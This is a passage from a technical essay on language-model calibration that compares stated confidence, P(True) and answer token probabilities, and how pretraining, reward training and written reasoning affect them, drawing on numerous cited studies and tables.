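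Common misconceptions can produce the reverse. Asked how long a goldfish's memory lasts, a model might give "three seconds" a probability of 0.80 because people repeat that claim so often. Its training text also includes articles that debunk the claim, so P(True) might be only 0.15. If the model then stated 80% confidence, it would match its answer probability even though it rates the answer as probably false. This is easiest to imagine in a base model. If a model has absorbed the misconception, both probabilities will be high and misleading.

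Adding up the probabilities of an answer's different wordings, as semantic entropy does, would fix the tides example but not every case. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) uses the question "What's an example of a noble gas?", which has seven correct answers. Helium and neon are different answers, so adding up wordings doesn't combine them, and all seven have to share the probability. Their average can't exceed 1/7, yet a perfect judge would give each of them a P(True) near 1.

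### How Kadavath and colleagues measured P(True)

Kadavath and colleagues worked mainly with base models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters. They sampled each answer at temperature 1 and then asked the model in a new prompt whether that "proposed answer" was true or false.

They first tried the true-or-false format on answers that people had written, pairing each correct option from a multiple-choice test with a randomly chosen wrong one. The largest model was well calibrated on these answers, except that it was overconfident near 0 and 1. It had more difficulty judging its own answers. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) usually stayed near 50% and was poorly calibrated. Adding 20 worked examples improved calibration much more than it improved the ranking of right answers above wrong ones.

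Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped, at least for short answers. For instance, before judging whether James Monroe was the third US president, the model would see a list that included Thomas Jefferson twice. The benefit was smaller for code and mathematical word problems. Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were far more likely to be correct than the model's answers in general, and this advantage grew with model size. Kadavath and colleagues took this as a sign that models' ability to check answers improves faster than their ability to produce them.

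The results show that P(True) is a respectable confidence score, but also that it depends on the context in which it is scored. Twenty worked examples about other questions changed P(True), even though they contain no evidence about the question being scored. It is more reasonable for the five samples to change it, because disagreement among them is evidence about the model's reliability.

The same study also defines P(IK), for "I know", as the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, estimated before it gives any answer. The researchers sampled 30 answers per question and trained an extra output on the model to predict how many would be right. On new trivia questions, this output distinguished questions the model could answer from those it couldn't with an AUROC of 0.864, but it was often poorly calibrated on other kinds of task. An example they credit to Owain Evans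 shows how the probabilities can differ. A model is asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100, and it picks a number in that range at random. The probability that it answers "51" is 0.01, P(True) for that answer should be near 1, and the model's chance of being right, which P(IK) estimates, is about three in four.

### Measuring the disagreement

Other researchers study the same contrast by comparing a generator (the model when it produces an answer) with a validator (the same model when it evaluates an answer). *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (2023) defines a model as consistent if it outputs "yes" when asked whether its own output is correct. For example, the model might rewrite a sentence to be funnier and then evaluate whether the new version is funnier.

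A yes-or-no verdict doesn't show how strongly the model favours each answer. *RankAlign* (2025) therefore scores many candidate answers to each question, including ones the model wouldn't choose, and correlates the generator's log-odds with the validator's. (The log-odds of a probability $p$ are $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$.) A weak correlation counts as a gap between the two.

*Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* disputes that generator and validator scores should match, since a model wouldn't be expected to name helium and oganesson equally often, although both are noble gases. Likewise, "heart attack" is more common than "myocardial infarction" but no more correct. In one of the paper's examples, the validator scored most correct answers above most incorrect ones, but some incorrect answers had much higher generator scores than correct ones, partly because they were short, generic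 and close to the wording of the prompt.

I find no reason in any of this to call the generator dishonest: it is doing a different job.

When a model is asked to name a noble gas, the probability it assigns to "oganesson" measures how likely it is to give that answer. That probability can be low without contradicting a stated confidence of 95% that oganesson is a noble gas.

The two scores also differ as guides to correctness, and neither wins consistently. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compares them in the same models on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. These are the expected calibration errors under one of its two verification prompts:

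| Model | Answer score, summed over tokens | Answer score, averaged over tokens | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.576 | 0.383 | 0.320 |
| Phi-2 | 0.131 | 0.134 | 0.080 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.216 | 0.119 | 0.275 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.155 | 0.166 | 0.252 |

P(True) has the lowest error for two of the models and the highest for the other two. The ranking also depends on the metric. By Brier score, P(True) is better than the averaged answer score for Qwen-7B (0.253 against 0.268) but still worse than the summed one (0.204).

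*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) reports that many models gave nearly every answer to its scientific questions a P(True) close to 1, and that these scores had no meaningful relation to whether the answers were right. A stated confidence that matched such a score would not help a reader tell right answers from wrong ones, even if it revealed something about the model.

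The score can't always be read from the first token of the verdict. *Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, points out that this token may be neither "True" nor "False". Some models start with formatting, and reasoning models start with a marker that opens their reasoning. The study therefore searches the reply for the position where one of the two words appears. By then a reasoning model may have reconsidered the question, so the probability describes its opinion after that reasoning, and not necessarily its opinion when it answered.

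Answering and checking also appear to be partly separate skills. *UQ* (2025) finds that the ability to validate answers to hard questions grows faster across models than the ability to produce them, which fits what Kadavath and colleagues saw in much weaker systems. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), training models only to solve problems barely improved their judgments of solutions and sometimes made those judgments worse.

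Stated confidence and P(True) both concern whether the answer is correct, which gives P(True) one clear advantage over the answer probability as a standard. But the main attraction of the answer probability is that it played a part in producing the answer, and P(True) did not. P(True) comes from a new prompt after the answer is written. It amounts to a one-word report with a recorded probability, so comparing it with a written percentage means comparing two reports.

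### Confidence in one's own answer

If P(True) measured a fixed opinion about an answer, it shouldn't matter who gave the answer. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested this on six open chat models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. They placed an answer to an MMLU question either in the model's side of the conversation or in the user's message, and then asked for confidence in three ways. They repeated the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. In every case, average confidence was higher when the answer appeared to be the model's own:

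| Measure of confidence | Increase, six open models | Increase, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 15.8 points | 7.6 points |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 points | 11.2 points |
| Verbal scale, "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 points | 22.2 points |

Calibration was also worse, with ECE for the open models higher by 0.098 for P(True) and 0.261 for the verbal scale. The researchers note that sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users, would have shifted confidence in the opposite direction. They suggest that the models implicitly treat their own output as reliable, on the assumption that they would only have given an answer they were confident in.

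At most one of the four answers described as the model's "own" was the one it would have chosen, because the researchers placed each option in the model's turn. The experiment therefore measures the effect of attributing an answer to the model. The percentage prompts also differ slightly in wording, since one refers to "your answer" and the other to "the answer". However, the increase also appeared on questions without options. On grade-school mathematics problems, P(True) was 19.5 points higher for answers in the model's own turn.

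Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also added up a model's confidence in each of the four options. Only one option can be right, so the total should ideally be 100%. It averaged between 198% and 315% when the answers were attributed to the model, and between 135% and 243% when they came from the user. The researchers see this as further evidence of overconfidence and inconsistency.

Totals above 100% don't necessarily mean that a model has contradicted itself. Suppose a model knows it gets 80% of such questions right but can't work through this one again. If the conversation shows that it answered A, it should be 80% confident in A, and if a separate conversation shows that it answered B, it should be 80% confident in B. Four such conversations, each showing a different answer, would total 320% without any contradiction. The totals do show that a model's confidence depends heavily on which answer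 the transcript shows it gave, even though it could have gone back to the question and checked.

A model reports very different confidence when it has to consider the alternatives together. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* asks models to list the possible answers and give them percentages that sum to 100, with "None of the above" for anything left out. On open-ended questions, this cut GPT-4.1's calibration error from 0.277 to 0.100, while its accuracy stayed at about 67%.

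Some of the preference remains even when the author is hidden. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to medical image questions in a fresh conversation, without knowing which model had produced them. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were higher when the judge had produced it, even after adjusting for lenient judges and for errors that fool everyone. This is probably because the gap in knowledge that led to the error also affects the check. P(True) therefore can't serve as an independent test of the answer probability, especially for errors a model makes consistently.

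The attribution effect complicates faithfulness tests. A chat model normally states its confidence in an answer it gave in its own turn, but the format used by Kadavath and colleagues presents a "proposed answer" without attributing it to anyone. Suppose a model states 90% confidence, and its P(True) is 0.90 when the answer is in its own turn and 0.74 when the user proposes it. The model is perfectly faithful under the first version of P(True) and overconfident by 16 points under the second, even though the answer and the weights are the same.

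### Why string probability works better for grammar

Linguists have had a version of this debate for longer, and they have a stronger case for treating probabilities as the standard. Hu and Levy compared direct measurements with prompted ones on four tasks. In the simplest, they gave the model "A butterfly is a flying insect with four large" and recorded the probability it assigned to "wings". They also asked the model which word was most likely to come next. The probability is the ground truth in this task because the model's prediction is its distribution over next words, so a prompted answer that differs from that distribution describes the prediction incorrectly.

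Linguists usually test whether a language model has learned a grammatical rule by comparing the probabilities it gives to two sentences that differ in a single feature, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". Both have the same length and topic, so most of the irrelevant influences on probability cancel out, and a model that has learned the rule should give the grammatical sentence a higher probability. The test depends only on which sentence is more probable. It doesn't require the probability of "Every child has studied" to equal the probability that the sentence is grammatical, and the two would be far apart because almost any whole sentence is very improbable.

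Researchers who test stated confidence compare a percentage with an absolute probability, which is still affected by influences that would cancel in a comparison of two similar sentences. Comparing the probabilities of "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Sydney" would be informative, but the model's preference would reflect how often people write each sentence as well as which one is true. Hu and Levy also found that prompted answers agreed less with direct measurements as the task became less like predicting the next word. Their tasks all concerned language, and judging whether a factual claim is true is presumably even less like predicting the next word.

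Song, Hu and Mahowald added a control that matters for any test of introspection. For a pair of sentences $S_1$ and $S_2$, their direct measure of a model's preference is

$$\Delta\text{Direct} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2).$$

They computed a second preference, $\Delta\text{Meta}$, from the model's answers to questions such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" If a model can introspect, its answers should correlate with its own string probabilities. But they might also correlate with those of any similar model, because both models learned the same English. The researchers therefore correlated each model's answers with the string probabilities of all 21 models, including versions that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training.

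If a model's answers correlate at 0.45 with its own probabilities and at 0.44 with those of a nearly identical model, the first correlation is not good evidence of self-knowledge. The grammar experiment found a similar pattern, in which the more similar two models were, the better one's answers tracked the other's probabilities. The two methods also agreed only weakly on individual pairs (a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), even though both were usually accurate. The experiment didn't find introspection, but that doesn't prove it is absent. The same control applies to stated confidence, which can rise and fall with a model's token probabilities because some questions are hard for every model, even if the model has no access to its own probabilities.

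Even in grammar, prompting sometimes works better than string probability. In *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, Robert Pasternak tested 17 models on emphasis. If Lucy did nothing yesterday except swim, "Lucy only SWAM yesterday" fits and "Lucy only swam YESTERDAY" doesn't. Every model gave the right sentence the higher probability more often than chance, and in small models string probabilities did better than prompts. But several larger models did much better when asked to choose between the two sentences, and the largest Gemma 4 model reached 95.3% accuracy when prompted.

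Pasternak's explanation is that models rarely produce capitals or bold type unprompted, so the low probability of such formatting obscures the difference between the sentences. This problem doesn't arise when a model only has to read the formatting. To test the idea, he marked emphasis with random strings of symbols, which a model would be even less likely to write. Accuracy generally fell, but less for the forced choice than for string probability, and the number of cases in which the forced choice was significantly better rose from five to twelve.

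He compares string probability to production and prompting to comprehension, and regards them as complementary. Similarly, in the tides example, a model may be unlikely to generate "lunar gravity" but still classify it as correct when prompted.

### The probabilities behind a written percentage

A written percentage has a token distribution as well. When a model writes "95", it has given some probability to "9" as the first digit and some to other digits, and it has done the same for the second. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, use these probabilities to compute an average:

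$$c = \sum_{d=0}^{9} d\,(10\,t_d + u_d),$$

where $t_d$ and $u_d$ are the probabilities of the digit $d$ in the tens place and the units place. Suppose a model that writes "95" gave the tens digit probabilities of 0.6 for 9, 0.3 for 8 and 0.1 for 7, and the units digit 0.8 for 5 and 0.2 for 0. The tens contribute 54 + 24 + 7 = 85 and the units contribute 4, so the weighted confidence is 89%.

The formula is an approximation, as the researchers acknowledge, because the model chose the 5 after writing the 9 and might have favoured a different second digit after an 8. If its answers would have averaged 94% after a 9, 81% after an 8 and 75% after a 7, the exact average would be 88.2%. Calculating the exact average would require running the model again for each possible first digit. The error is probably small in most cases, since the tens digit makes up most of the total.

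Their motive was practical. On a set of film reviews that models had to label positive or negative, Qwen3-32B wrote only eight different percentages, and more than half were exactly 95. Someone who wanted at least 98% accuracy on the labels they kept had to reject 39.7% of them, because no written percentage offered a finer cut. With the weighted confidences, rejecting 28.1% was enough. Averaged over four classification tasks, the results for Qwen3-32B were:

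| Confidence | AUROC | ECE | AUARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability of the label | 0.623 | 0.283 | 0.723 |
| Written percentage | 0.661 | 0.235 | 0.713 |
| Weighted percentage | 0.670 | 0.234 | 0.736 |

AUARC (the area under the accuracy-rejection curve) is the average accuracy of the remaining labels as one progressively rejects the least confident ones. Weighting improved AUARC by 2.3 points, but it raised AUROC by only 0.009 and barely changed ECE. So the main gain seems to be resolution, with at most a little extra information about which labels are right. Both the weighted and unweighted percentages had better AUROC and ECE than the label's token probability, which stated confidence would have to match under the usual assumption.

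### Whether the two numbers measure one belief

Merdjanovska and colleagues expected the written percentage to correlate with the weighted percentage, which is the average of the written number's digit distribution, because both "measure the same underlying belief of the model". The rank correlation averaged 0.89. Their premise doesn't cover the token probability of the label, so it can't support the claim that stated confidence and answer probability share a source.

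The correlation isn't strong evidence for the premise either. The written number comes from the same distribution that the formula averages, so the number and the average would correlate whatever the distribution represented. The correlation would be just as high if a model had only learned to write "95" after easy questions and "85" after hard ones.

The average is also hard to interpret when the distribution has more than one peak. A model might put half its probability on "20" and half on "90", which gives a weighted confidence of 55%, a figure the model would never write. The model may have two competing assessments of the answer, in which case 55% is a fair summary. Or it may have no settled view and choose between the numbers arbitrarily, as it might choose "4" for a die roll without any belief about the die. The small improvement in AUROC suggests that the discarded probabilities carry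 some information about correctness, but it is far from enough to show that they express a belief.

*ConfTuner* trains a model through its distribution over the percentages 0 to 100. If the model gives percentage $i$ a probability of $q_i$, its expected squared error, which the paper calls the tokenized Brier score, is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{100} q_i\left(\frac{i}{100} - y\right)^2,$$

where $y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training reduces this error.

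Suppose a model answers a certain kind of question correctly 70% of the time. If it always writes "70", its expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If it writes "50" half the time and "90" half the time, its weighted confidence is still 70%, but its expected score is 0.25, which is worse. The paper proves that, in general, the best distribution puts all its probability on the percentage closest to the true chance of being correct.

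Training on one set of multi-step reasoning questions reduced the average ECE over five test sets from 0.277 to 0.108 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.378 to 0.287 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.439 to 0.188 for Ministral-8B. None of the three came close to perfect calibration. In a perfectly trained model, the digit distribution would have no spread, so the weighted and written percentages would be identical. The model would write "70" with a probability of 1 for an answer with a 70% chance of being true, even if the probability of generating that answer was 0.25 or 0.95.

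## What training does to token probabilities

Pretraining, the first stage of a language model's training, rewards accurate probabilities for the tokens in a text, much as *ConfTuner* rewards accurate percentages. Developers then usually train the model further, often with rewards, and this can change the probabilities a lot even if the model learns no new facts. A token probability of 0.9 can therefore mean different things in two models that know the same amount.

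### Log loss and the true frequency

During pretraining, a model predicts the next token of existing texts. Its loss on each token, called log loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a certain opening continues with "Canberra" in 60% of texts and with "Sydney" in 40%. If the model gives "Canberra" a probability of $q$ and "Sydney" the rest, its average loss is

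$$L(q) = -0.6\ln q - 0.4\ln(1-q).$$

The slope of this function is $-0.6/q + 0.4/(1-q)$, which is zero only at $q = 0.6$. The loss there is 0.673, compared with 0.693 at $q = 0.5$ and 0.984 at $q = 0.9$. The model minimizes its loss by giving the true frequency. Exaggeration raises the loss sharply because log loss is large when a token the model gave a low probability turns up.

If a base model can't recall where an obscure painter was born, but 60% of similar painters in its training text were born in Paris, it minimizes its expected training loss by giving "Paris" a probability of 0.6. A probability like that behaves much like a degree of belief, which is probably the best reason to trust a base model's probabilities.

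But the model could also give "Canberra" a probability of 0.6 because 40% of the writers were wrong. Log loss does not distinguish a model's ignorance from the writers' mistakes. It rewards calibration about text, in which tokens given 60% come next 60% of the time. The model is also calibrated about facts only if the texts are right as often as its probabilities imply, which is not the case for popular misconceptions.

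The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) gives examples from TruthfulQA, a benchmark whose wrong answers are chosen to be statistically appealing. One question asks for the surname of a guitarist called Elvis who was the son of an actor. GPT-4 chose "Presley", but the answer is Perkins. The base version of GPT-4 did only slightly better on TruthfulQA than GPT-3.5, and most of the improvement came after training with human feedback.

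### Why base models can be calibrated about meanings

Log loss applies to tokens, so it isn't obvious that it would calibrate the probability of an answer's meaning. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues offer an explanation in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025). They sample 50 answers to a question at temperature 1, group them by meaning, and use the largest group's share as the model's semantic confidence. The model is semantically calibrated if, among questions with 70% semantic confidence, the most common answer is right 70% of the time.

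Suppose a model has a semantic confidence of $c$ on some set of questions and is right on a fraction $a$ of them. One could adjust it by multiplying the probability of every string in the top group by $e^\tau$ and rescaling everything to add up to one. The average log loss would then change by

$$\Delta L = \ln(1 - c + c\,e^{\tau}) - a\tau.$$

At $\tau = 0$ the slope of this expression is $c - a$, the confidence minus the accuracy. A small adjustment in the right direction therefore lowers the loss if the two differ, and no adjustment lowers it if they are equal. With $c = 0.7$ and $a = 0.6$, setting $\tau = -0.44$ lowers the confidence to 0.6 and the loss by 0.023. Nakkiran and colleagues prove more generally that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment chosen according to its confidence would reduce its loss.

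The rest of the explanation is less certain. The paper assumes that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy to learn. To make this improvement, the model has to shift its probabilities from the first token onwards, so it needs to estimate which answer it will end up giving, but not whether that answer is correct. The paper proves that a small extra circuit could make the adjustment if such estimates were available, but not that training would find this circuit, and it calls the whole mechanism a conjecture.

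Nakkiran and colleagues tested calibration in more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. Each prompt contained five worked examples. Nearly all the base models, even those with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a word or a full sentence. More accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones.

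Instruction-tuned models were often miscalibrated, usually toward overconfidence. Three versions of Mistral 7B help identify the training stage responsible. The base version and a version fine-tuned on example replies, also with log loss, were both better calibrated than a version that was fine-tuned and then trained with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO).

Base models also became miscalibrated on mathematics when they reasoned in writing first, but they were underconfident. If 30 of 50 attempts reach the right answer and the other 20 give various wrong ones, semantic confidence is 60%, even though the most common answer is almost always right. The theory doesn't predict calibration in this case, since a model usually can't tell what the result of a long calculation will be before doing it.

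To test that part of the theory, the researchers trained small add-ons to predict the distribution of a model's own answers from the question alone, for five base models and three styles of answer. Calibration was good where the add-on predicted well. This test is attractive because it can predict calibration without an answer key. However, the bad predictions came from the reasoning prompts and from the smallest model answering in sentences, so the 15 results mostly repeat the contrast between direct answers and reasoning.

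The theory covers only questions that resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues expect TruthfulQA to behave differently for this reason, though they didn't test it. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because one could explain poor calibration on any question set by saying the questions are unlike the training text. The result also covers only a model's confidence in its top answer, not every probability it assigns.

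*A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models* (Chen et al., 2023) reported findings that "somewhat" contradict the view that pretraining improves calibration. Some of the disagreement may arise because, as Nakkiran and colleagues warn, earlier studies use different notions of confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues' own evidence is strong for meaning-level probabilities, but it doesn't extend to the probability of a single string, which researchers usually compare with stated confidence.

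### How rewards sharpen a distribution

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model learns to produce replies that people prefer, as scored by a reward function. Other training gives rewards for answers that a program can check. In both cases, developers often add a penalty that keeps the new model $\pi$ close to a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, typically the one they started from. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) explains that the penalty is there to prevent the model's language from drifting. Training then aims to maximize

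$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(a)] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $r(a)$ is the reward for answer $a$, the KL divergence measures how far the two distributions are apart, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. The best possible $\pi$ is

$$\pi^*(a \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)\, e^{r(a)/\beta}.$$

The odds between two answers are therefore multiplied by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference in reward. Suppose the reference model assigns 60% to "Canberra" and 40% to "Sydney", "Canberra" earns 1 more unit of reward, and $\beta$ is 0.25. The odds grow by a factor of $e^4$, or about 54.6, from 1.5 to 81.9, which makes the probabilities 98.8% and 1.2%.

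This can happen without the model learning anything about Australia. If the raters had preferred "Sydney" by the same margin, its probability would have risen from 40% to 97.3%. With a stronger penalty ($\beta = 1$), "Canberra" would have reached only 80.3%. The final probability depends on the reward gap and the developers' choice of $\beta$, as well as on what the model knew.

The formula has the same form as the adjustment in Nakkiran and colleagues' theory. Pretraining tends to leave no adjustment of this form that would improve prediction, while reward training adds one that increases reward. On text that actually splits 60/40, the tuned model's log loss would be 1.78 instead of 0.67.

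Rewarding only correct answers doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose 60% of the painters in the earlier example were born in Paris and the rest in Lyon. A model that answers "Paris" 60% of the time and "Lyon" 40% of the time is right 0.36 + 0.16 = 52% of the time, while one that always answers "Paris" is right 60% of the time. Without a penalty, the reward is highest when "Paris" has a probability of 1. Always answering "Paris" is sensible, like always naming Claire in the lottery example, but the probability now describes a strategy for choosing answers, while the model's uncertainty about the painters is still 60/40.

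Researchers disagree about how closely real training follows this pattern. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* describes training with a KL penalty as redistributing probability within the pretrained distribution. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) cites researchers who found that post-training mostly sharpens what the base model could already do, and others who argue that it produces real improvements. If a model does learn something from its rewards, part of the rise in probability is justified, but the probability alone doesn't show how large that part is.

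### Calibration before and after

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* includes an early comparison of token probabilities before and after further training. On part of MMLU, the probabilities that the pretrained GPT-4 gave to the options A to D closely matched how often those options were right. The match was much worse after further training.

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found that RLHF generally worsened the calibration of Llama 2 70B's probabilities too. They then asked whether stated confidence would do better. For five chat models, they compared it with a meaning-level answer probability, which they estimated by sampling ten answers and taking the share of the most common one. These are the calibration errors, with answer probability first and stated confidence second:

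| Model | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.140, 0.068 | 0.256, 0.234 | 0.451, 0.389 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078, 0.024 | 0.219, 0.201 | 0.445, 0.350 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074, 0.049 | 0.216, 0.265 | 0.432, 0.440 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089, 0.072 | 0.181, 0.204 | 0.409, 0.345 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.151, 0.071 | 0.266, 0.196 | 0.405, 0.386 |

Stated confidence had the lower error in 12 of the 15 comparisons. Asking for four guesses, each with a probability, often reduced error further, and GPT-4's error on SciQ fell from 0.201 to 0.056. On TriviaQA, GPT-4's error would have been about three times as large if it had faithfully reported its answer probabilities.

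Stated confidence had a smaller advantage in ranking answers. When Tian and colleagues measured how accurate a model is if it answers only the questions it is most confident about, stated confidence did better in only eight of the 15 comparisons. They sampled the Claude models with a top-p threshold of 0.7, which can make answers agree more often than they would under the model's full probabilities. They also tested models from 2023, and not every chat model has sharpened answer probabilities.

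### Restoring calibration

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, 2025) attribute aligned models' poor calibration to "preference collapse". If 60% of people prefer one reply to another, training can lead a model to favour the more popular one almost every time. They argue that this effect carries over to multiple-choice exam questions, where the model strongly favours one letter whether or not it is correct.

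They took four models that had gone through RLHF or DPO and fine-tuned them on 3,000 multiple-choice questions, using log loss on the correct letter. This is the same loss as in pretraining, but the target is now the right answer, so the best prediction is how often each option is true. They compared the method with temperature scaling, which leaves the model alone and picks the temperature that gives the best calibration on a separate set of questions. The calibration errors were:

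| Model | Similar questions: before, temperature, fine-tuned | ARC-Challenge: before, temperature, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Tulu | 0.195, 0.113, 0.024 | 0.121, 0.068, 0.069 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142, 0.060, 0.038 | 0.085, 0.022, 0.033 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156, 0.067, 0.054 | 0.133, 0.116, 0.023 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201, 0.080, 0.065 | 0.132, 0.099, 0.042 |

Accuracy rose slightly for all four models. A variant that also trained them on the text of the questions raised accuracy on similar questions much more. The Llama model went from 62% to 83%, but was left with an error of 0.090. Xiao and colleagues chose these models because they were badly calibrated. The official Llama 3.1 8B was decently calibrated in their tests, so preference training evidently doesn't always harm calibration this much.

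The sharpening formula suggests that one temperature may not be enough to restore the reference model's probabilities, because rewards add to the log-odds and temperature divides them. With the earlier reward gap, a temperature of about 10.9 would turn 98.8% back into 60%. But if the reference model was 90% confident on a question, training would have raised that to 99.8%, and the same temperature would bring it down to only 64%.

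These repairs also weaken the argument that Keeling and Street considered for reading probabilities at a temperature of 1. That temperature is natural for a base model because log loss calibrates the probabilities produced at it. After reward training, a different temperature may give better calibrated probabilities from the same weights. Someone checking whether a stated 75% is faithful would have to decide whether to compare it with the original probability or the corrected one.

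*Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) uses the pretrained model to recalibrate its post-trained version without changing any parameters. This may be useful for estimating correctness, but it would be a strange standard of honesty, because a chat model's report would have to match the probabilities of an earlier model. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) changes the reward instead. It combines a reward for correct answers with one that makes agreement among sampled answers track correctness, so reward training needn't always aim at the sharpest distribution.

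### Answer probabilities after written reasoning

A reasoning model's written working becomes part of the scoring context for its answer. If $r$ is a reasoning trace, the probability of an answer given only the question is an average over all the traces the model might have written:

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, r).$$

Suppose a model's reasoning leads to "Canberra" 60% of the time and to "Sydney" 40% of the time, and the model gives whichever answer it reached a probability of 0.99. A researcher who reads the probability after one trace will see 0.99 in either case. That number mainly shows that the answer agrees with the reasoning before it. The probability of "Canberra" given only the question is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01, or about 0.60.

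*Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) separates these quantities and notes that models typically give the tokens they select a probability above 0.99. Averaging over every possible reasoning trace is impossible, so the method uses only a few important reasoning tokens and changes one at a time.

*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) reports an extreme case of this effect. A vision-language model (one that processes images and text) reasoned and answered, then did so again with its earlier replies still in view. The log probability of its answers was clearly below zero at first but rose almost to zero after one round, which means a probability near 1. In ordinary use, wrong answers tended to have higher probabilities when the reasoning had mentioned them more often. Repeating a wrong answer is no evidence for it, so this finding is good support for the view that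 the probability partly reflects the preceding text.

In many reasoning traces, the answer settles well before the end. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) tracks the probability of the final answer through the reasoning, scaled so that 0 is the probability without reasoning and 1 is the probability after all of it. For GPT-OSS-20B on mathematics problems, most values were close to 0 or 1, so the probability jumped rather than rising gradually. Across the question sets, a Gemma 4 model often settled on its answer after 13–23% of the trace, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43–68%.

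*Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (2026) asks the model for its current answer before it finishes and computes that answer's length-normalized probability. Answers with higher values were more likely to be correct, and the values predicted even better whether an answer would match the model's final one. The paper explicitly doesn't treat these values as calibrated probabilities of being correct.

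Answer-token probabilities can still be informative when they are close to 1. For four of the five reasoning models that Zhou and colleagues studied, certainty over the final answer was a better guide to which response to a question was correct than certainty over the reasoning or the closing summary. Small differences, such as 0.97 versus 0.999, may carry information even if neither number is a believable probability that the answer is correct.

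Measuring confidence over long stretches of reasoning can work less well. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, examined a popular score that averages token confidence over windows of 2,048 tokens and keeps the lowest average. The score mostly measured the length of the reasoning when tested on a small reasoning model's 16 attempts at each of 500 mathematics problems. Length alone ranked the attempts at least as well, and after accounting for length, the score did not help predict correctness.

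A model's stated confidence may also depend on its reasoning trace. In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) gave 270 factual and mathematical questions to a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek R1. When the model had to answer immediately, its stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.56. They also made it reason for longer by adding "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. With about 200 tokens of reasoning, AUROC on the factual questions rose from 0.66 to 0.84, while accuracy hardly changed (51% to 53%).

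Podolak and Verma gave the DeepSeek model's reasoning traces to a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, to find out where this information came from. GPT-4o-mini listed the answers considered in each trace and predicted which one the DeepSeek model would choose. The entropy of that prediction served as its uncertainty. With about 3,400 tokens of reasoning, GPT-4o-mini reached an AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.851 for the DeepSeek model's own stated confidence. Podolak and Verma conclude that the DeepSeek model cannot directly access its uncertainty and has to infer it from the alternatives it has written down.

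The close match in reliability doesn't fully support that conclusion. The rank correlation between the two scores was only 0.57, so they often differed on which questions were uncertain. The researchers had also prompted the DeepSeek model to reason about its confidence, and the printed example contains the sentence "My confidence is high", so in some traces the reader may simply have seen a statement of how sure the model was. And when the researchers sampled ten answers without any reasoning, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88. The model's distribution over answers therefore contained plenty of information about its likely mistakes before it reasoned, even though its stated percentages didn't reflect it.

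## Studies that correlate stated confidence with token probability

If a model's stated confidence describes its token probability, the two should rise and fall together across questions. Several research groups have tested this, usually reporting a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when there is no relationship. Most of the correlations they found for individual questions are low.

### The first correlations

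Kumar and colleagues compared the two signals in six models on five sets of multiple-choice questions. These are the lowest and highest rank correlations for each model:

| Model | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| GPT-3 with instruction training and RLHF | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| GPT-3 with instruction training | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| GPT-3 | −0.04 | 0.01 |
| Zephyr-7B | −0.14 | 0.15 |
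| Phi-2 | −0.05 | 0.07 |

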